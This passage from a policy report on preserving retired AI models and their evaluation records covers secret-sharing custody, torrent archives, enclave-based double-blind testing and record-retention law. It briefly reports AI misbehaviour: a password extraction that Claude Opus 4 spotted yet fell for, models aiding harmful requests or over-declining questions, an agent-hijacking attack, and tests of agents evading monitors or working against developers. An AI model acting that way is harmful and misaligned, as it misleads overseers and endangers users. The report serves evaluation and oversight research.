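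The essay treats these ideas as reasonable but unrealistic. Relief from penalties removes one reason to withdraw a model but gives the developer no reason to keep it, and an old model with weak safeguards can still embarrass the company. The essay also argues that lawmakers probably would not grant the relief, because many early models can produce illegal content. Charging users would exclude people who cannot pay, and a developer could refuse access to a journalist who wanted to expose its faults. Publishing the models would preserve them best, but developers gain little from it and might help competitors if an old model still contains some of their "special sauce".

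The objection about incentives is strong, because developers probably won't set up such a service without pressure from customers, funders or governments. The objection about money is weaker if the host runs models only occasionally. For the price of serving one model permanently, a shared host could revive 26 models a year for two weeks each. Storage would add very little, since cold storage for all 38 of Anthropic's current and retired model versions would cost about $900 a year if each took up 2 terabytes.

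A session would still cost a research team about $16,000, so a public fund might have to pay for some sessions. An independent committee could choose which projects to fund. But it could not make a developer cooperate, and a project would need that cooperation unless the host already had the weights and the right to run them.

### How copies affect loss and theft

Giving more organisations a copy makes a model more likely to survive and also more likely to leak. The size of both effects depends on how reliable the custodians are. The following calculation uses invented rates. Each custodian has a 2% chance each year of losing its file for good and a 1% chance each year of having it stolen. Over thirty years, the chance $s$ that one custodian still has the file and the chance $q$ that a thief has taken it are

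$$s = 0.98^{30} \approx 0.55, \qquad q = 1-0.99^{30} \approx 0.26.$$

With three full copies, the model survives unless all three custodians lose it, and it leaks if a thief robs any of them:

$$P(\text{survives}) = 1-(1-s)^3 \approx 0.91, \qquad P(\text{leaks}) = 1-(1-q)^3 \approx 0.60.$$

Secret sharing splits a file so that no custodian can read it alone. In the version considered here, any two of three shares rebuild the file. A secret number such as 7 can be split using a random straight line that has the value 7 at $x=0$, for example $y = 7+4x$. The three shares are the line's values at $x=1$, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Two shares determine the line and therefore the secret, but a line through only one of the points could have any value at $x=0$, so one share reveals nothing. Real systems use arithmetic that keeps the numbers within a fixed range, and they usually split a short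 encryption key instead of the whole file. Each custodian then holds the encrypted model and one share of the key.

If each custodian has a chance $p$ of keeping its share, the chance that at least two do is

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3.$$

Substituting $s$ gives a 57% chance of survival, and substituting $q$ gives a 17% chance that a thief gets two shares. The table adds two cases, with the same invented rates, in which the developer also keeps an ordinary copy. "With repair" means that somebody checks all the copies or shares every year and, if enough remain, replaces any that are missing.

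| Who holds the model | Survives 30 years, no repair | Survives 30 years, with repair | Leaks within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 55% | 55% | 26% |
| Three custodians with full copies | 91% | Over 99.9% | 60% |
| Three custodians with shares | 57% | 97% | 17% |
| Developer and one custodian, both with full copies | 79% | 99% | 45% |
| Developer with a full copy, three custodians with shares | 80% | Over 99.9% | 38% |

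Without repair, shares hardly improve survival, because two of the three custodians must last thirty years and each has only a 55% chance of doing so. Repair greatly improves it, since the model is then lost only if too many custodians fail in the same year. The retention checks in the previous section are therefore far more useful when another custodian can replace what is missing.

The arrangement in the last row is the best in the table for a closed model that its developer keeps anyway. Adding three shares makes the model more likely to survive than adding one full copy does, and less likely to leak.

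The custodians can reduce the theft risk further by renewing the shares every year. In the example, they add a random line that is zero at $x=0$, such as $y=5x$. The shares become 16, 25 and 34, and the secret is still 7. A thief who took the old first share, 11, and later the new second share, 25, would calculate $-3$ instead of 7. Thieves must now steal two shares within the same year to get the key, and the probability of that over thirty years is about 0.9%. With the developer's own copy included, the chance of a leak is about 27%, almost the same as if the developer alone held the model. Renewal works only if the custodians delete their old shares.

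### What the calculation leaves out

All these figures assume that losses and thefts at different custodians are independent, but three universities might store their copies with the same cloud company, depend on the same grant or use the same faulty software. A court order in one country could reach all the custodians there. If the same events always hit all three, full copies and shares are no better than one copy, with a 55% chance of survival and a 26% chance of a leak.

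Adding a 0.5% yearly chance of an event that destroys all three full copies together lowers their chance of surviving with repair from over 99.9% to 86%. Putting custodians in different countries, with different funding and storage systems, may therefore help more than adding a fourth custodian of the same kind.

If custodians share a weakness, such as one password that opens two of their systems, a thief can get two shares at once, so the true risk of theft for shares is higher than 17%.

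Secret sharing also protects the model only in storage. To run a test, somebody has to rebuild the key and load the complete weights onto chips, where an intruder could copy them. Secret sharing therefore does much less to protect a model that researchers use every month than one that nobody opens for ten years.

### When a developer or custodian fails

Holding shares doesn't give custodians permission to rebuild the model, but an escrow agreement can set out in advance when they may. Under such an agreement, the owner deposits something with an agent, who hands it over only if certain conditions are met. Business customers have long used escrow to get a program's source code if its supplier goes bankrupt.

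For a model, the agreement should cover a change of owner and a decision to delete the model, as well as bankruptcy. Hugging Face is changing owners as a successful company, and a buyer could also take over a model developer and abandon its promises about old models. The agreement should specify which organisation receives the model and whether that organisation may run it for researchers, publish it or only store it.

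The custodian can fail too, so the agreement needs to name a successor and provide money for the transfer. The original project funding for BioImage Model Zoo, a collection of open models for analysing microscope images, has ended. Dörr and Serrano-Solano report in *What's next for AI4Life?* that the research organisation Euro-BioImaging now coordinates its governance, together with six founding partners. According to AI4Life, the files are stored at EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute, and backed up automatically on the research archive Zenodo. This is a working example of two custodians, although the models are open, so theft is not a concern.

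EMBL-EBI also has a broader archive, BioAIrepo, which it announced on 26 February (EMBL-EBI, 2026). EMBL-EBI's *BioAIrepo* describes it as a pilot within BioStudies, an existing database. Life scientists can deposit weights, descriptions and other files, and the first models cover fields including microscopy and protein structure. Building the archive into an established database is sensible because the institute already maintains the storage. But BioAIrepo links to training datasets stored elsewhere, so if a link breaks, researchers will have the weights without the data. It also depends on scientists choosing to share their models, so it doesn't show how to get commercial developers to deposit theirs.

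### Peer-to-peer archives

Volunteers are already preserving open-weight models with BitTorrent, a system in which people download pieces of a file from each other. A seeder is someone who has the whole file and offers it to others.

| | LibreAGI | Pirate Face |
|---|---|---|
| Who can join | People whose application the operators accept | Anyone, without an account |
| What it carries | Open-weight models, especially those at risk of disappearing | Open models already on Hugging Face |
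| Reported size | No published total in Alvy's account | More than 669,000 "eligible" models |
| How it checks files | Against the original sources | Against the hashes on Hugging Face |
| Protection against loss | Extra credits for sharing rare models; a signed public catalogue | Downloads from other users, with Hugging Face as a second source |

In *LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial*, Alvy (2026) explains that LibreAGI gives members four times the basic credits for sharing a model when only one copy is left. This is a good rule for an archive, since volunteers would otherwise mostly share popular models. If LibreAGI closed, members could use the signed catalogue to rebuild the network.

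Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* promises links that "can never be taken down". The graphics on its home page show models with 1,240 or 1,800 seeders, but these seem to be illustrations. The actual models listed there have between one and nine seeders, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at 765 gigabytes, has one. A model can be "eligible" without any volunteer having copied it, so 669,000 is a poor measure of how many models would survive if Hugging Face closed.

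Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each seeder has a 30% chance of leaving each year and nobody new arrives. A model with one seeder then has a 17% chance of still being available after five years, and one with seven seeders has a 72% chance. After thirty years, both are almost certain to be gone. The files survive for decades only if new volunteers keep replacing those who leave, and no one has promised that they will.

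Much of this copying is legal. The models that Pirate Face highlights have Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, which let anyone share copies if they include the licence and copyright notices. Other open-weight models' licences have more conditions, so volunteers need to check each one. Neither project offers a lawful way to share a closed model whose weights have leaked.

Peer-to-peer copying also makes a release impossible to undo. If researchers later find that an open model is dangerous, or that a set of transcripts contains private messages, they can ask people to delete their copies but can't make sure they do. The withdrawn datasets that Luccioni and colleagues studied circulated in this way. This matters less for open weights, because the developer has already given up control by publishing them.

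### What the Protein Data Bank shows

The Protein Data Bank began in 1971 with seven protein structures. Biologists deposited the measured positions of the atoms in a common format, mainly so that other biologists could examine them. Nobody in 1971 could have planned for DeepMind to use the collection half a century later to train AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. Aevermann and colleagues list the data bank among the shared collections now used for AI models in biology.

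Since 2003, its partner centres in the United States, Europe and Japan have maintained one common archive and distributed the same data. Users get a single authoritative collection that doesn't depend on any one building or government.

The data bank also long accepted structures without the measurements behind them, and did not require the measurements for X-ray structures until 2008. Later researchers could recalculate old structures with better software and correct some mistakes, but only where depositors had supplied the measurements. If an evaluation archive keeps scores without the logs, researchers will likewise be unable to recalculate or correct them.

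The comparison with protein structure archives works better for evaluation results than for models. A protein structure is a table of numbers that anyone can read, while a model also needs software and expensive chips. Biologists had a strong reason to deposit structures, because journals came to require it before publication. Developers of closed models don't need a journal's approval to sell access, and they would be giving a custodian something that competitors want to steal. On the other hand, a lost model is harder to replace than lost protein data, because nobody can retrain an identical copy, whereas a biologist can usually measure the protein again.

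### Which arrangement suits which material

| Material | Most suitable arrangement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, public outputs and public transcripts | Several full copies with one catalogue of corrections | Copies are cheap and leaks don't matter |
| Logs with personal data or secret test items | The tester keeps them, with a shared index and an encrypted backup | Access needs control, but one research group may not last |
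| Open-weight models | Two or more institutions, with peer-to-peer copies as an extra | Institutions can promise long-term care; volunteers cover models they overlook |
| Final weights of closed models | The developer keeps a full copy, and independent custodians hold renewable shares | The model can outlast the developer with little added theft risk |
| Training checkpoints of closed models | The developer keeps them and lists them in a shared index | They are too large to copy routinely |

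An exceptionally dangerous closed model may need to stay with one custodian in an offline facility, even though this makes its loss more likely. The case for outside shares is much stronger for ordinary retired models, but it depends on custodians that can keep a secret for decades and developers willing to use them. A shared index requires much less trust. Developers could start one now by listing the models they already keep, and decide about outside copies later.

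## Testing closed models without handing them over

With a shared index, researchers could find out which retired models a developer still holds. To test one, they would also need access to it, and both they and the developer have secrets to protect.

Developers mainly want to protect the weights. Training the most advanced commercial models has cost tens of millions of dollars, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), and theft could also threaten national security. Developers may also want to hide a model's architecture, its full written reasoning and the results of internal tests.

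The evaluator wants to keep the test items private. If a developer trains a later model on them, even by accident, that model may score well only because it remembers the answers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. Some items are also dangerous to share, because a good question about biological weapons can reveal which facts matter. An evaluator who uses an ordinary API has to send every item to the developer in readable form. The developer can promise not to store the items, but the evaluator can't check that it keeps this promise.

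A retired model can't learn the test items, because its weights no longer change. But the developer could train newer models on them, and the evaluator could then no longer use them to compare old models with new ones. This risk matters less to an evaluator who only wants to test retired models.

### What each kind of access allows

| Arrangement | What the outsider gets | What the developer learns about the test | Possible tests on a retired model |
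|---|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the test | A report, sometimes with its confidential parts | Everything | Any test the developer agrees to run, but outsiders have to trust the result |
| Ordinary API | Answers to the outsider's own prompts | Every prompt | New prompts, if the developer reopens the service |
| Deeper researcher access | Also unfiltered versions, written reasoning or checkpoints | Every prompt | Also tests for dangerous abilities, and searches of the reasoning |
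| Evaluators inside the company | Internal systems, records and staff | Most of the work | Potentially all of these, plus old internal logs |
| Protected hardware | Only the results that both sides agreed to release | Usually the test's code, but not its items | Fixed tests with secret items |

Outsiders can partly check a developer's own tests without running the model. For example, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR (2026) then published a review of the evidence and of the parts Anthropic had removed from the public version. An archive could keep such unredacted reports sealed for later reviewers.

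Reopening the ordinary API for a retired model would reveal almost nothing new, because the public already had access to the model. Trade secrets are therefore a poor reason to refuse this access, though the developer would still have to pay to run the model.

Deeper access usually comes with conditions. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning for an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, had access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the API's biological filters switched off.

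Testers often have only a short time with a model before its launch. miclchen reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that the UK's government testers received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch. With a retired model, there is no upcoming launch, so testers could spend months on the same work. But they could repeat an earlier evaluation exactly only if the developer had kept the version they tested. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised to keep pre-release checkpoints.

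### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used the other's public API and relaxed some filters outside its own models that would have blocked the tests.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI received the other's weights. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) explains that Anthropic also couldn't run tests that needed the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. By contrast, OpenAI's report quotes Claude's reasoning at length. In one excerpt, Claude Opus 4 recognised an attempt to extract a password and decided not to reveal the password. It then gave the password away in its reply, by writing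 that the user's message was not equal to the password and spelling it out. A grader who saw only the leaked password would not know that the model had spotted the trick.

Anthropic used an AI agent to invent situations and play the users in them. Claude Opus 4 then graded about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns, usually blind to which model it was grading. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with harmful requests, such as planning attacks, more readily than o3 or the Claude models did. OpenAI (2025) reports that in its tests for false statements, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more false statements.

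Neither company treats the results as a precise comparison. Anthropic had built its scaffold for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes using tools in about 6% of all transcripts. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of these mistakes to the scaffold. OpenAI concluded that standard scaffolds would make later exchanges easier.

The companies showed each other their results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. Their public reports contain average scores, excerpts and a few longer examples, but not the full set of transcripts, so outsiders cannot regrade all the conversations with a better judge. Repeating Anthropic's tests exactly would also require the agent used in them, which ran on an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic had trained to be helpful without the usual refusals.

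OpenAI will soon retire several of these models, including o3 and GPT-4.1. After that, the stored transcripts will be the main evidence for anyone who wants to re-examine these results, but neither report includes a plan for keeping the transcripts.

Rivals are also unreliable partners for a permanent archive. Earlier in the month the reports appeared, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms, according to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*. Bowman and colleagues expect such closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take so much organising. They think publishing test materials would reach more people with less effort. Anthropic has published materials for SHADE-Arena, a test of whether an agent can complete a harmful side task without a monitoring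 model noticing.

### Joint testing by governments

Government institutes don't sell competing models, and some can work with classified information. In 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with its US counterpart, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI and Anthropic then agreed to give the US institute access to their major new models before and after release. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that the two governments had agreed to develop a common approach to testing. Their institutes jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 before its release, according to a December 2024 entry on the UK institute's website.

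Longer access can change a result. The US institute, since renamed CAISI, found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit them. After more work, it built an attack that combined the flaws with a method for hijacking AI agents and succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A team that stopped after a week or two might have reported the flaws as harmless.

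The institutes have therefore shared results and run joint tests. Inspect AI, the UK institute's evaluation harness, gives other testers a common tool. But none of these announcements describes a shared archive of transcripts or continued access to retired models. The 2024 agreements cover "major new models", which suggests that the parties weren't considering older ones.

An institute could become a custodian of its own logs, but secrecy rules might prevent outside researchers from reading them. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, is also working with the non-profit OpenMined on evaluations that protect both the developer's and the evaluator's data. The project is meant to inform voluntary standards.

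### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The two companies have since put this into practice quite differently.

Six METR employees now have office space and company computers at Anthropic, and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, and METR can object to these publicly. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

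OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz quotes their terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Models and records it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, records of interventions in training |
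| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Relevant checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Internal models and systems, not specified in detail |

The pledges therefore cover some stored logs and checkpoints, but mainly from recent work that the company has selected. The published terms don't mention retired models. METR may in practice be able to reach old weights at Anthropic, since it has much the same access as the risk teams, but Anthropic hasn't said so. The terms also don't require either company to preserve the evidence after an assessment ends. In five years, someone who wants to check METR's conclusions about the reinforcement-learning run will need the same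 checkpoints and transcripts. The agreements could solve this with little effort by listing the files each assessor used and setting a minimum period for keeping them.

Later checks matter because these teams have little time. The researchers who investigated OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and used AI agents for much of the reading, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the researchers wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong or missed key details. If OpenAI keeps the logs, better software could find more in them later.

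Critics say that OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that OpenAI often approves the members of an assessor's team and can withhold information to protect its intellectual property. A researcher says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

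The criticism of the promise is fair, because employees normally have access to much more than selected records and a list of approved contacts. But the material in the table goes well beyond what outsiders can get through an API.

### The OpenMined trial with GPT-2

The protected hardware described earlier, which can prove which model a server is running, can also keep two parties' data secret from each other. Trask, Messing and colleagues explain this with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes. They agree on a program that compares two numbers and reports only who has more. The program runs in an enclave, a part of the hardware that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Both check the enclave's signed statement that it is running the agreed program before they send their numbers.

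In 2024, OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the UK institute. They ran the enclave on Microsoft's cloud with an Nvidia H100 chip and used OpenMined's PySyft software to manage the approvals.

| Participant | What it supplied | What the method hid from it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GPT-2, in place of one of its own models | The questions and answers |
| UK AI Safety Institute | The test code and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions | The weights |

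Anthropic could read the test code, and the outside researcher could see the model's architecture. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the procedure in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*:

1. **Drafting.** Each side provided a fake version of its model or data, with the same format but invented content. The researcher used these to write and try out the test code.
2. **Review.** Both organisations read the code and the rules for its inputs and outputs. They could check the enclave's signed statement, and nothing ran until both had approved.
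3. **Running.** The model and the questions travelled to the enclave over encrypted connections, and the enclave ran the code.
4. **Closing.** Only the researcher who had started the run received the result. The enclave then deleted what remained and shut down.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives a running time of under two hours once the model and data were in the enclave. According to OpenMined's more precise account, preparing and approving the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds on a joint call. Participants spent 1 minute and 11 seconds of that waiting for the transfer, the run and the result, and the rest discussing and approving the code.

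The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out. It used GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and five questions, far too few for a real test, so it wasn't evidence that the method works for a large model. It also wasn't evidence that either side would trust the method with a real secret, because both the model and the questions were public.

### The larger trial with Gemini

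Two years later, Google used the method on a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights it doesn't publish. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the trial in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own secret prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

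OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an evaluation in which the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the prompts or responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses themselves. This arrangement is useful for an archive because AVERI could keep the item-level data.

A model's code can also contain trade secrets, which makes it hard for the evaluator to check that the code won't copy the prompts. PySyft lets each side black out parts of its code. Software then confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and none that could send data out.

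Google couldn't fully use this safeguard, because rewriting Gemini's code with only open-source operations would have taken too much engineering. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that it couldn't inspect all the code. Google also ran the cloud and the service that verified the enclave's signed statement. An enclave is supposed to stay secure unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude against a user, but here the cloud provider was also the developer of the model being tested. The trial is therefore good evidence that the method can run a commercial model, but weaker evidence that it can protect test items from a dishonest developer.

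The air gap matters more for the evaluator than for the developer. A score with three decimal places has about 1,000 possible values, or roughly 10 bits of information, so copying a 2-terabyte model through its scores would take about 1.6 trillion runs. But a test of 500 questions, at 100 tokens each, fills only about 200 kilobytes, so one hidden connection could leak all of it almost instantly.

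Model size is another limit. The Gemini trial used one H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the trillion-parameter model assumed earlier would need at least 25 such chips for its weights alone. Trask, Messing and colleagues plan to extend the method to groups of connected machines. They don't expect speed to be the main problem, since the enclave slows the calculations by less than 5%, and legal agreements and code review take much longer.

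### What enclaves could do for retired models

The model does not need to be in public service for this procedure to work. A developer could load a retired model from cold storage into an enclave, let several evaluators run their tests, and shut it down again. The evaluators could compare the file's hash with a registered one to confirm the model's identity. Testing a retired model this way would be especially useful with a new set of secret questions, because the evaluator could later use the same questions on newer models.

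In principle, an enclave could also run tests that need the weights, such as the activation-based test for evaluation awareness described at the start of this report. If the developer approved the code, the enclave could release the final measurement without revealing the weights or activations.

Open-ended research would be much harder. Interpretability researchers often change their code many times in a day, but both sides have to approve every change. If each approval took about 27 minutes, as in the 2024 trial, 50 revisions would take more than 22 hours of meetings. The enclave is also a poor fit for agents that need the open internet, because it blocks outside connections to protect secrets. An evaluator working inside the company is better for both kinds of work.

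Similar methods could cover other stored material. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* reports that EleutherAI and OpenMined have used PySyft to let an outsider examine a non-public training dataset. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that could prove a developer had run particular tests at regular intervals during training. The developer would need to store the results, but outsiders could rely on them without receiving every checkpoint.

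### Why a developer might agree or refuse

Beers and Toner point out that developers in OpenMined's trials have kept the right to refuse any request. Better hardware removes one excuse for refusing, but developers also need a reason to agree, unless a regulator can compel them.

Sharing can save money because one company doesn't have to repeat tests that another has already paid for. But a developer that publishes its logs saves money for its rivals, and gains only if they publish theirs too. Saving money is therefore a weak reason to start an exchange, though it is a reason to join an existing one.

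Credibility is a better reason for an individual company, because customers have more reason to believe a good score if the developer never saw the questions. The benefit shrinks if the developer chooses a friendly evaluator. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued that companies in this role shouldn't have other significant business with the developer.

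Companies can also learn from each other's failures. OpenAI found it useful that Anthropic's tests covered unusual situations, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to the press. Even the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, accepts that outsiders may notice problems that internal teams miss.

Trade secrets become a weaker reason to refuse as a model ages. Competitors can learn little from an old model's answers, though they may still learn methods the company uses from its training logs. CNA reports that, according to Reuters' sources, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared such leaks. But the same information can be necessary for judging a model's risks.

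Unflattering comparisons also matter less for retired models. When OpenAI and Anthropic published criticisms of each other's models in 2025, both could point to newer models that they said were better. A developer might accept harsh results about a model it no longer sells, especially if its rivals submitted models of the same age to the same tests.

Liability doesn't fade in this way. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company in that position may fear that a researcher will find more incidents in its old transcripts and that a court will treat them as evidence. This is probably the strongest reason to refuse access to logs, and protected hardware doesn't address it, because the risk to the company comes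 from what the researcher finds.

Competition law is a weaker obstacle. It generally bars rivals from coordinating prices or output, and exchanging plans for future models could raise suspicion, but test results for retired models reveal little about any of these. An agreement among developers to delay new models until the models pass a common test would be legally riskier than sharing those results. An archive is safer if an independent custodian collects the material and each developer decides separately what to contribute.

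## What the law requires to be kept or deleted

The EU and three US states require AI developers to keep records about their models. These records are mostly documents and summaries, and none of the laws requires a developer to keep the model itself. Other laws can force a developer to delete logs or a whole model.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A high-risk system is a product or service for a sensitive use, such as software that ranks job applicants. An agent that books flights would not normally count as one. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of tasks and be built into many systems. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties because of the models' "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations.

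The state laws apply to frontier models, which take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What they must keep | How long | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: documents on high-risk systems | Providers | Technical documentation, with test logs and signed test reports | 10 years after the system goes on the market | National authorities, on request |
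| EU AI Act: logs of high-risk systems | Providers and the organisations that use the systems | Automatic logs of the system in operation | At least 6 months | National authorities, on request |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Providers | Technical documentation; for systemic-risk models, also test methods and results | 10 years for the EU representative of a foreign provider; no stated period for others | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
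| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed it | Model documentation and descriptions of tests; records of serious incidents | 10 years after release; 5 years for incidents | The AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Whatever they black out in published documents | 5 years | Nobody named |
| New York RAISE Act, final version | Frontier developers | The same | 5 years | Nobody named |
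| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers; the audit rule binds only large ones | The same, plus the auditor's full report | 5 years; the audit report for deployment plus 5 years | The auditor sees unredacted material; officials and the public get a redacted report |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act's most detailed rule on test records applies to high-risk systems. The provider's file must describe the test methods, the data and the metrics, and include test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Someone could often repeat a test from such a file, but the Act doesn't require the file to make that possible or define how detailed a test log must be.

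The automatic logs in the table's second row record events while people use the system, so they aren't evaluation transcripts. They could still help a later researcher, but six months is a short time to keep them for retroactive tests, since the model may still be on sale when the logs expire.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Duties for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, now start on 2 December 2027, after a 16-month delay. Duties for Annex I products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, after a 12-month delay.

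The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A developer that tests a model privately and then abandons it therefore has no duty under the Act to keep the results.

### General-purpose models in the EU

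The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the July amendment left them in force. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers must document the model's architecture, training process and data. For systemic-risk models, they must also document how they evaluated the model and what they found. The documentation must include the number of parameters, but providers don't have to keep the parameters themselves.

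The voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their safety evaluations and results for ten years after a model's release. The report they send to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more.

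The Code also requires these evaluations to be reproducible, so it comes closer than any other current rule for general-purpose models to requiring records that would let someone repeat a test. But five samples from a test with 1,000 items are 0.5% of the outputs. If the Office doesn't ask for the remaining outputs while the developer still has them, later readers may get a good description of the test but almost none of the model's answers.

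Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to test a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when a provider's documents aren't enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

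This is the strongest legal route to testing a closed model, but it is unclear how far it applies once a developer has retired the model. If the developer has deleted the weights, the Commission has nothing to test, and the developer has broken no retention rule by deleting them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the July changes, but that role doesn't make a deleted model available for testing.

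### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws use nearly the same wording for most of their duties. A large frontier developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a frontier model. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must then keep "the unredacted information" for five years, in the words of AGORA's copy of the California law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

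This duty covers only the contents of the published document, including anything blacked out. Suppose a developer gives a model 100 tasks about biological weapons and publishes one sentence about the result, with the success rate blacked out. The developer has to keep the success rate for five years but doesn't have to keep the 100 transcripts, because they were never part of the document.

New York's law originally went much further. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to record their tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure" and to keep these records for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. Even this version didn't require them to keep the model itself, so outsiders might have been able to repeat the procedure only on other models. That would still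 have been useful for comparing old results with new ones.

The governor agreed with lawmakers to change this version before signing it on 19 December 2025, and signed the changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the original as in force from 19 March 2026. The final text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original and does not require developers to keep test records that would allow the tests to be repeated. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the state's online code.

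The final New York law could indirectly protect an archive. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the state can fine them up to $1 million the first time they fail to follow it. If a developer included its voluntary promise to keep old weights in that framework, breaking the promise could become a violation. Developers don't have to include such a promise, however, and the law doesn't expressly list failure to keep redacted information among the violations that can be fined.

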